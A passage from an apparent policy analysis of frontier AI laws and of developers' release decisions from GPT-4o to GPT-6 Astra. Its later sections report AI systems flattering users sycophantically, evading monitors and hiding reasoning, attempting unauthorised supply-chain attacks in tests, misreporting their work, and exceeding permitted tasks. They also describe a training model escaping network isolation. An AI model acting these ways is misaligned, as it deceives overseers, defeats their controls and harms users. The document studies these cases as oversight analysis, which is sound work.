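The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly. It covers a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. The harms alleged against Character.AI would fall outside this definition. So would the $100 billion drop in Alphabet's market value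 after Bard's mistake about a telescope, because the law does not count lost share value as property damage.

New York's RAISE Act started out stricter. The bill lawmakers passed in June 2025 banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it that December after agreeing on changes with the legislature. The amendment cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

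The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, no longer includes the ban on risky releases. Most of what remains closely follows California's law. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The act also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, so the requirements could become stricter without a new vote.

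Illinois passed SB 315 in May 2026 by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The law also follows California's, but adds an annual independent audit of large developers. No other state requires this, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can see unredacted documents and cannot have a financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a redacted version of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later.

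The auditor judges whether the company followed the law and its own framework, and does not have to decide whether a model was safe enough to release. An auditor could therefore give a good report to a company that carefully followed a weak framework.

### Which models cross the thresholds

Researchers often estimate the computing used to train a model by multiplying its number of weights by its number of training tokens, then by six. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. This is about one-thirtieth of the European threshold and one three-hundredth of the American one. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for GPT-4. Under today's rules, GPT-4 would face the stricter duties in Europe but would not count as a frontier model in California.

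The state laws covered only a few models in 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The laws also apply to developers based elsewhere whose models are available to people in those states.

A release to a small group may not count as a launch. All three states exclude access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model, and Illinois also excludes access for research. This sensibly lets developers use outside testers without first publishing a report. But a developer might describe a limited public trial as an evaluation, as Microsoft perhaps could have done with Bing in India. A court might not accept that, because the people using Bing were looking for information.

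### The rules compared

| Rule | Who it covers | What triggers a duty | Before release | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | The 15 companies that signed | A model beyond the best of mid-2023 | Internal and external tests | No assigned body | No set penalty |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Signatories, at first 16 | Severe risks from a frontier model | Risk assessment against the company's own thresholds | No assigned body | No set penalty |
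| Company frameworks, from 2023 | The company that wrote it | A dangerous capability named in the framework | Capability tests and matching safeguards | Mainly the company | The company decides, unless a law applies |
| Government testing, from 2024 | Companies that agree to it | A major new model, or since 2026 one above a classified threshold | Access for government testers | Government testers | No set penalty |
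| White House accord, 2026 | The six companies that signed | Training or deploying frontier models | Internal controls, but no required report or set test | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee | No set penalty |
| EU AI Act and Code | Developers offering general-purpose models in the EU | Entering the market, with stricter duties for systemic risk | Documentation and, for systemic risk, tests and safeguards; a report to the AI Office from Code signatories | European Commission | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; possible recall |
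| California SB 53, from January 2026 | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Launch of a new or substantially changed model | Public report by launch, with risk tests summarised by large developers | Attorney general and Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California | As in California | Attorney general and a new state office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
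| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California | As in California, with the framework due from 2028 | State agencies and, from 2028, a yearly outside auditor | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

The state fines are tiny for the largest companies. Alphabet took in $1 million about every two minutes in 2022. In the decision rule, a fine that size would hardly change the cost of a failure. The laws may have more effect by forcing companies to disclose what they found, because a plaintiff, journalist or investor could then use those findings against them.

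European fines can be large, up to 3 per cent of a company's revenue. In 2024 that maximum would have been a little over $100 million for OpenAI and more than $7 billion for Microsoft. A parent company's maximum fine is based on revenue from all its businesses, including those that have nothing to do with AI.

### Whether ownership changes the rules

The state laws treat independent labs and labs owned by parent companies differently through their revenue threshold, although none of these rules sets separate standards for the two. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it.

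Suppose Alphabet sets up a new lab and an independent start-up raises $3 billion from investors, but neither the lab nor the start-up has any revenue. If each trains a model above the threshold, the state laws treat Alphabet's lab as a large developer from its first day, because Alphabet's revenue counts. The start-up is not a large developer, because investment isn't revenue. It must publish a basic report and disclose critical incidents, but it does not need a safety framework or, in Illinois, an audit. In all three states, the fines for breaking these publishing and reporting rules apply only to large developers.

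Counting affiliates' revenue stops a large company from avoiding the rules by putting its lab in a small subsidiary. California's lawmakers also had a sensible reason to exempt small developers, as they wanted to avoid burdening less advanced companies. They acknowledged that smaller companies' models might also become dangerous and that the state might then need another law. But Shavell's work suggests that companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause have the weakest reason to be careful, and a revenue threshold exempts some of them from rules that might make them more careful.

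Investment without control does not make two companies affiliates. If American courts agreed with Britain's competition regulator that Microsoft did not control OpenAI, Microsoft's revenue would not count as OpenAI's. Google's licence deal with Character.AI probably did not make the two affiliates either. xAI and SpaceX are more clearly affiliates, because xAI is now part of SpaceX, according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*. Even before xAI joined SpaceX, Elon Musk's control of several companies might have made those companies affiliates.

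The threshold does not distinguish between today's leading labs, since OpenAI and Anthropic both earn far more than $500 million a year. It would have mattered more in 2022, when OpenAI was small and launched ChatGPT, though ChatGPT's model was also trained with far too little computing power to qualify. The threshold could matter again if a well-funded start-up builds a powerful model before it has many customers.

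New York and Illinois also require large developers to tell the state who owns them, and independent labs have more to disclose. If the developer or its ultimate parent is a private company, it must list everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of the developer, along with anyone who did in the past five years. If the owner or ultimate parent trades on a stock exchange, it has to list only those who own at least 50 per cent. A private lab would have to name a large company that owned 10 per cent of it, even if that company had no control over its releases.

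## Three releases that tested the rules: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4

Between May 2024 and July 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI each released a major model while American law required almost no safety testing or reporting. Before these releases, OpenAI and Google had signed the White House commitments of 2023, and Google and xAI had signed the Seoul commitments. OpenAI was independent, Google DeepMind belonged to Alphabet, and xAI, one of Elon Musk's companies, had merged with his social network, X.

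### GPT-4o's week of testing

OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a single model for text, images and speech, on 13 May 2024. It was the first major model OpenAI tested under its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. According to a Washington Post report reprinted by the Sun Journal, OpenAI's leaders set a May launch date, and testers squeezed the framework's evaluations into a single week to meet it. Three people familiar with the matter said some of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process," and complained that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

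A member of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" but said a week was enough to complete the tests. The team had rehearsed and had spent hundreds of thousands of dollars to have human evaluators ready in several cities. In April it had also agreed with executives, including Mira Murati, that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

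The fallback plan makes the single week easier to defend, because a bad result could have changed which version OpenAI released. But the plan also made it easier to keep the launch date. The team had warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to study the results, which would have been a problem if a result was hard to interpret or the earlier version had the same fault.

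OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. OpenAI held back some of the model's multimedia features for more safety work and promised to allow more time in future. Many of the dismayed employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, and they seem to have worried less about this model than about what the company would do when a more dangerous one was due for release.

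Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after GPT-4o's launch. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His complaint was about the company in general, not these tests.

OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card in August, nearly three months after the launch, although it had published GPT-4's on launch day. Competition may have affected the schedule, since OpenAI announced GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference, but the date alone doesn't prove this.

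### The update that flattered users

OpenAI kept changing GPT-4o after its release. On 24 April 2025, it began rolling out an update that made the model sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the problem, OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

As well as complimenting users excessively, the updated model could encourage their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, which it supplied.

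OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually detailed account of how a company approved a bad release. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each reply on qualities such as whether it is correct, safe and liked by users, and calls these scores reward signals. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably rewarded agreement. This and the other changes in the update had each looked like an improvement, but OpenAI thought that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

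OpenAI ran several checks before the launch.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Maths, coding, conversation and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not block the launch |
| Expert testers | How the model behaved in conversation | Some thought it felt "slightly" off |
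| A/B test | How a small number of users responded to the new version | They seemed to like it |

None of the checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the launch process. Some expert testers were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style. OpenAI weighed their vague doubts against encouraging numbers and launched because users in the trial had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

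OpenAI's A/B test missed GPT-4o's flattery because it measured whether people liked the replies, and people like flattery. A larger test would only have made the company more confident in the same mistake. Small tests miss rare faults, but this one was common enough for users to notice within days. The failure weakens OpenAI's general case for learning from public use, because feedback can mislead a developer that rewards the wrong thing.

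OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday users' reactions and its own monitoring had shown that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could do this only because it ran the model on its own servers.

OpenAI then promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even if the A/B tests looked good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try a model first, and announce even small updates. It had not announced this one because it expected the change to be subtle. These changes were sensible, and they were needed alongside the Preparedness Framework, which deals with dangers such as cyberattacks and biological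 weapons.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged his suicide. They also criticised OpenAI for shortening the model's testing in 2024. Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before the flattering update, so that update cannot have contributed to his death. The case therefore concerns whether earlier versions of GPT-4o, which OpenAI did not withdraw that spring, were already dangerous to vulnerable users.

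### Gemini 2.5 Pro's missing model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental on 25 March 2025. Anyone could use it for free from that day, according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most powerful AI. Google advertised the model as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" but published no safety report. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out on 16 April, 22 days after the release.

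The complaint was that Google had broken its promises to governments. In 2023 it had promised the White House that it would issue safety reports on its most powerful new models. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, judged that this promise almost certainly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Seoul, Google had also promised to explain whether outsiders, including governments, helped assess its models. It did not answer Nolan and Kahn's questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro.

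Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch on 3 April that the company had not published a card because it considered the release "experimental". That reason has some merit, because a model still under development may change within weeks, and a card for the old version could mislead people about the new one. But an experimental model can give the same dangerous help as a finished one, and Google hadn't limited this one to a small group. According to Jen Gennai, the same label had limited what Bard's reviewers could recommend.

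Google DeepMind said it had tested the model before release with both "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations". If so, it had at least some results on 25 March and could have published a summary. The delay is therefore evidence of slow reporting, but it is weak evidence about whether the testing was adequate. Google did not say how long the tests had taken.

When the card appeared, it was six pages long. Kevin Bankston, who advises the Center for Democracy and Technology on AI, called it "meager" and worrisome. Google told Fortune that it was "inaccurate" to suggest it had broken its commitments, and said a fuller technical report would follow once the final version became generally available, as it did in June. The White House commitments set no deadline for the reports, so Google could argue that a late one still counted. But people deciding whether to use a model need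 the report when they start using it. In a letter that August, reported by Fortune (2025), British lawmakers accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments".

Google's competitors also fell behind. OpenAI had released its research tool, Deep Research, weeks before publishing a card for it, and later decided that GPT-4.1 did not need one because it was not a frontier model. Critics also found Meta's report on Llama 4 too short.

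The exposure hypothesis explains little about this case. It predicts that Google will try to avoid failures that make people doubt its search engine, but hardly anyone chooses a search engine by whether the company publishes model cards on time. Google could have tested carefully and still thought the report could wait.

### Grok 4

In late June 2025, Musk complained that xAI's chatbot, Grok, was too "woke" and said the company would retrain it, according to eWeek's *Everything to Know About Grok 4*. On 4 July he announced that Grok had improved significantly. Its new standing instructions told it not to shy away from making politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X, made other antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI launched a new model, Grok 4, the next day.

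xAI launched Grok 4 without a system card. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) noted that Musk had been warning about the dangers of AI since 2014. xAI had not signed the White House commitments, but in Seoul it had promised to be open about its models' abilities and risks. Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher who advises xAI, said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless" and asked which evaluations xAI had run and whether it had run them properly. Marks worked for a competitor, but without a report nobody outside xAI could answer his questions.

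xAI apologised for the antisemitic posts. On 12 July it blamed them on a set of instructions, one of which told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct. Willison quotes an objection from another programmer, Ian Bicking, to blaming an earlier change in the instructions. Bicking pointed out that a small change of this kind does not turn other companies' models into Nazis. His objection applies to the later explanation too. Even if the instructions set off the posts, xAI must have trained a model that was unusually easy to set off.

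Grok 4 soon had a related problem. When someone asked for its surname, it searched the web because it did not have one, found jokes about the earlier posts and answered "MechaHitler". When someone asked what it thought about a subject, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions and looked up what xAI or Musk had said. xAI changed the instructions again and published the new ones. As with Bing's chatbot, web search let publicity about one failure cause another. A tester could have found the problem by asking one ordinary question, though before 8 July the search results would have been less embarrassing.

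xAI published a card for Grok 4 that August, about six weeks after the launch. It updated its safety framework on 30 December, two days before California's law took effect, and xAI (2025) stated that the framework complied with that law. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, covers malicious use and loss of control. It also covers the model's ability to help with weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. The law may have helped bring about this more regular reporting, although xAI had started publishing cards before it applied.

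The improvement may not have lasted. *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (Park, 2026) reported that the company launched its next model on 9 July 2026 without a card. This is one trade report, and the company may have published a card elsewhere or soon afterwards. If it did not, and the model was above California's computing threshold, the company may have broken the law it claimed to follow.

### The three launches compared

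Some of the evidence on who could delay a launch comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of companies' safety practices. It describes the companies' procedures in 2026, and their procedures may have been different when these models came out.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public access | 13 May 2024 | 25 March 2025 | 9 July 2025 |
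| Time spent on testing | About a week for the framework's tests | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Safety report | Nearly three months later | 22 days later | About six weeks later |
| Who could delay it | Executives, who could overrule the Safety Advisory Group | Executives, with no other body clearly able to stop a launch | Executives, with no procedure tying test results to the decision |
| What followed | More time promised for tests; a later update withdrawn | A longer report and complaints from lawmakers | New instructions and regular safety documents for a time |

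Google, the parent company, published its report soonest, and OpenAI took the longest. This order means little, because the reports differed in detail and each company's record varied from one model to the next. We also know far more about how OpenAI tested GPT-4o, mainly because its employees talked to reporters. xAI and Google may have tested their models for more or less time than OpenAI did. At all three companies, the people who wanted to launch made the final decision.

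### Grok's sexualised images

Grok caused a more serious scandal in January 2026, when people used it to make sexualised images of women and children without their consent. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI on 15 January. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), she alleged that Grok had altered real photographs of her, including some from her childhood, and that the results had spread on X. She said xAI had failed to remove the images after she asked for their removal.

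Within weeks, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X. In February the Irish Data Protection Commission began a large inquiry into how Grok had used Europeans' personal data, including children's.

SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, took over xAI on 2 February and sold shares to the public in June, which meant it had to tell investors about Grok's problems. In its *S-1/A*, a document filed for the share sale, SpaceX described Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode as deliberately less restrained than its standard products. It warned that these modes brought a greater risk of nonconsensual imagery, lawsuits and damage to its reputation. This was an unusually open acceptance of risk, though the lawsuits concern Grok's image tools in general, not just Spicy mode.

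X was bound to share the damage because xAI owned it and many of the images appeared there. In the filing, SpaceX warned that advertisers might leave and that Apple or Google might remove its apps from their stores. Such warnings are routine and are not evidence that X lost much business.

SpaceX also shared the legal costs. dev.ua quotes SpaceX as saying that "the Company and certain of its subsidiaries" were defendants in numerous lawsuits over Grok's images. *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that, as of December, SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible losses in court, partly because of these complaints. MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026) gives a lower figure for August. SpaceX might have paid some claims or reduced its estimate between those dates, and neither amount is for Grok alone.

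SpaceX was aiming for a valuation of $1.75 trillion, according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). The $530 million was about 0.03 per cent of that. A loss of that size would cripple many AI labs. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports that SpaceX raised $75 billion in the share sale. The scandal did not deter investors, though they might have paid more without it.

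The danger to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, is harder to assess. In March 2026 Starlink had about 10.3 million subscribers in 164 countries and other markets, and it generally needs each government's permission to operate. Some of those governments were investigating Grok. Ofcom, for example, also licenses satellite services in Britain. SpaceX told investors that regulators could cut off its access to certain markets over Grok or X, and that this had happened before, but it did not make clear whether Starlink could lose markets too. A regulator that wanted to punish X might hesitate to cut off people's internet connections.

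Google had left Character.AI's legal liabilities with the start-up, but SpaceX took over all of xAI, so people harmed by Grok may now be able to seek damages from a far richer company. Under the decision rule, SpaceX should be more careful with Grok than xAI was, because it has a larger business at stake and a higher *k*. But SpaceX was still offering the Spicy and Unhinged modes when it filed in June. Musk controlled both companies, so he may still have been deciding how much risk to take after the takeover, even if a failure could now cost more.

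### Scores for safety practice

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the dangers of AI. For its 2026 index, it collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, using public documents and a survey of the companies. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, current harms and governance. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the areas they knew best, and could decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then averaged the areas, on a scale where an A is worth 4 and an F 0.

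The December 2025 index used the same six areas but covered eight companies (Cumming, 2025). For 2026 the institute added the French lab Mistral and two indicators, one on serious incidents and one on military use, so changes in the grades may partly reflect the new indicators.

| Company | Ownership in June 2026 | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
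| Anthropic | Independent | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Independent | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Parent company | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Independent | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Alibaba | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | SpaceX | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Closely tied to a hedge fund | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Independent | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

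Ownership makes no clear difference to these scores. Without DeepSeek, which is hard to classify, the independent labs average 1.54 and the labs with parent companies average 1.21. But SpaceX had owned xAI for only four months when the institute stopped collecting evidence. If we count xAI as independent, the averages become 1.36 for the independent labs and 1.40 for the others. The independent labs also include both the best and the worst company in the table, so independence is a poor guide to a lab's score.

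Whether a company answered the survey is a much better guide to its ranking. The five that did (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives the experts more evidence and counts as an indicator. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a statement on superintelligence that the institute organised in October 2025. Both indicators reward cooperation with the institute as well as safety. The institute also acknowledged that it could not verify what companies told it, and that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. A lab that tested its models thoroughly but published nothing would probably score badly.

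The fall in xAI's grade is some evidence against the idea that a lab becomes more careful once a failure could hurt a larger business. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there in 2026. But for the first time, xAI also did not answer the survey. The scandal over its images began before SpaceX took over, and four months is a short time for a new owner to change a lab.

Labs of both kinds also retreated from their promises. The Future of Life Institute reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

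## Restricted and withheld models in 2026

In April 2026, less than two months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the public. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations. OpenAI, Google and Meta also restricted or delayed models that year.

### How restricted release works

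A restricted release starts with tests that show what the model could do if misused. Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic then limited access to about a dozen companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and some 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were supposed to use the model to find and fix the flaws in their own systems.

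A model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. Attackers can exploit a flaw only until people install a fix, so it makes sense to give defenders the model first and let them fix some flaws before attackers have a similar tool. Defenders lose this head start when another developer releases a comparable model without the same limits, and American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

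A developer can let people apply for access and check their credentials, instead of choosing organisations itself. OpenAI does this for security specialists through its Daybreak programme and for life scientists with its Rosalind model. Safeguards can also differ between users of the same model. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, to refuse more kinds of requests from people it has flagged as a possible risk. Checking credentials shows who somebody is, but not what they will do with the answers or who else can use their account.

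The developer then decides whether to widen access or stop. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter from Tech Trenches, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June. He thought it had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. The delay probably did cost Anthropic revenue, because customers could not buy the model during those months. However, only Anthropic knows how large its lead was, and announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell is also good advertising.

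### The government's request to OpenAI

The American government helped limit two later Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In the models' June system card, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The government was also involved in the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, where it is easier to tell what was voluntary because OpenAI published its own account of the government's request.

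OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June but let only a small group of partners use it. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the government had asked for this limited preview. OpenAI also said it had told officials who was taking part. Sam Altman reportedly told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". If he was right, officials could veto individual customers, which OpenAI's public statement did not mention.

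President Trump's order of 2 June was voluntary, and OpenAI described a request rather than a legal duty, so in principle it could have refused. It said it had agreed because this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", which suggests it expected a refusal to cause more trouble than a short delay would. Companies can find it hard to refuse a government that could later regulate them or buy from them.

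OpenAI objected to making such requests routine, arguing that they kept the best tools from users, developers, foreign partners and people defending computer systems. It released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

The GPT-5.6 preview is poor evidence of how much risk OpenAI wanted to take, because the company would presumably have released the model to everyone on 26 June if officials had not intervened.

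### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had its own reasons to restrict GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI announced that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

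Under the framework, this required OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards but not to withhold the model. OpenAI isolated the model more strictly, encrypted saved copies and monitored everything the model did. Before letting employees use Astra, it also required the model to pass an alignment test, which measures how reliably a model does what people intend and stays within the limits they set. OpenAI had revised its requirements only in August. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI considered the original framework, mostly written in 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own.

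OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September. Paying ChatGPT users and developers would get access over the following days, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. GPT-2's staged release had taken nine months. A first stage of a few days may catch a common fault, but it leaves outsiders hardly any time to study the model before its wider release.

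Tests of Astra's behaviour gave conflicting results. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of the previous model. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which involve tampering with software that other people will install, in a simulation. The Next Web gave the rates as 29.2 per cent of runs for Astra and 6.3 per cent for Sol.

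Both results could be right. The institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyberattack filters switched off, and a model that is better at hacking is more likely to complete an attack once it starts one. Astra might therefore misbehave less often in ordinary work but do more damage when it does, which could easily go unnoticed in an average over thousands of coding tasks.

OpenAI also found that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and Astra was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI had no evidence that Astra did this without being told to, but the company relies heavily on monitoring to control unreleased models.

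### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October, but announced on 28 September that it would not. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without asking for instructions.

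Part of the problem came from the new model's greater persistence. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult. A model that keeps trying is more useful, but it may also keep trying after it reaches a limit it should respect. Jain described this as a trade-off and said Astra "didn't quite meet the bar".

This is one of the clearest cases of a company stopping a launch because of its own tests. OpenAI disclosed the model's name, its planned release month and the kinds of test it did badly on. In 2024, by contrast, OpenAI reportedly planned GPT-4o's launch party before it knew the model's test results.

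But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold this model back, so the decision does not show that it put safety ahead of its business. Customers use Codex to change their own software, and a model that exceeds its permissions and misreports its work could ruin a customer's project. Customers would notice, and some would leave. A fault that helped somebody attack people who were not its customers would have been a harder test of OpenAI's motives.

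### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, explains how the company now reviews models. A model has to pass a safety review before each new stage, and the review covers the safeguards as well as the model. The fullest summary is *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
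|---|---|---|
| Research | Staff train and test it on isolated computers | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Employees use it for real work, with access to the internet, staff messages and OpenAI's code | Alignment, filters and monitoring |
| Public release | People and organisations outside the company use it | Alignment, filters and later investigation of misuse |

The protections change with the model's surroundings. During training, OpenAI does not know whether the model will behave safely, so it tries to isolate the model from anything it could damage. Isolation is no longer possible once employees need the model to work on the company's systems. OpenAI called this step a major change in risk. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may check decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

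OpenAI's controls had recently failed at the research stage. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a fault in its network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot, though OpenAI had meant to keep it offline. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, then halted training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated.

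OpenAI has since described a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This is an improvement if the old controls were slow, but it will save very little time if people spend two hours deciding whether to give the order.

The new process interrupted OpenAI's releases only briefly. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for professional users and developers on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra and a day before describing the stages of the process. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that a version of Sol for everyday conversation followed in ChatGPT on 23 November. Seven weeks may have been enough to correct the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra. The best evidence would be both versions' scores on the same tests of honesty and permission, measured against the same standard.

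### Google and Meta

Two parent companies, Google and Meta, also held models back that autumn. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and at first restricted access to it, Business Today reported. Earlier that month, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. According to ETV Bharat, he also implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

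These cases are harder to judge than GPT-6.1 Astra. "Safety and security concerns" could mean anything from a dangerous capability to an embarrassing bug, and a company that is behind schedule would rather give a responsible reason than admit the delay. Google's restriction doesn't seem to have slowed its other releases much. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, though the site is a weak source because it mainly republishes other people's articles.

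In 2022, Google withheld its chatbot while Character.AI launched one. By late 2026, independent labs and parent companies were all restricting some models and releasing others.

### What Anthropic delayed in November

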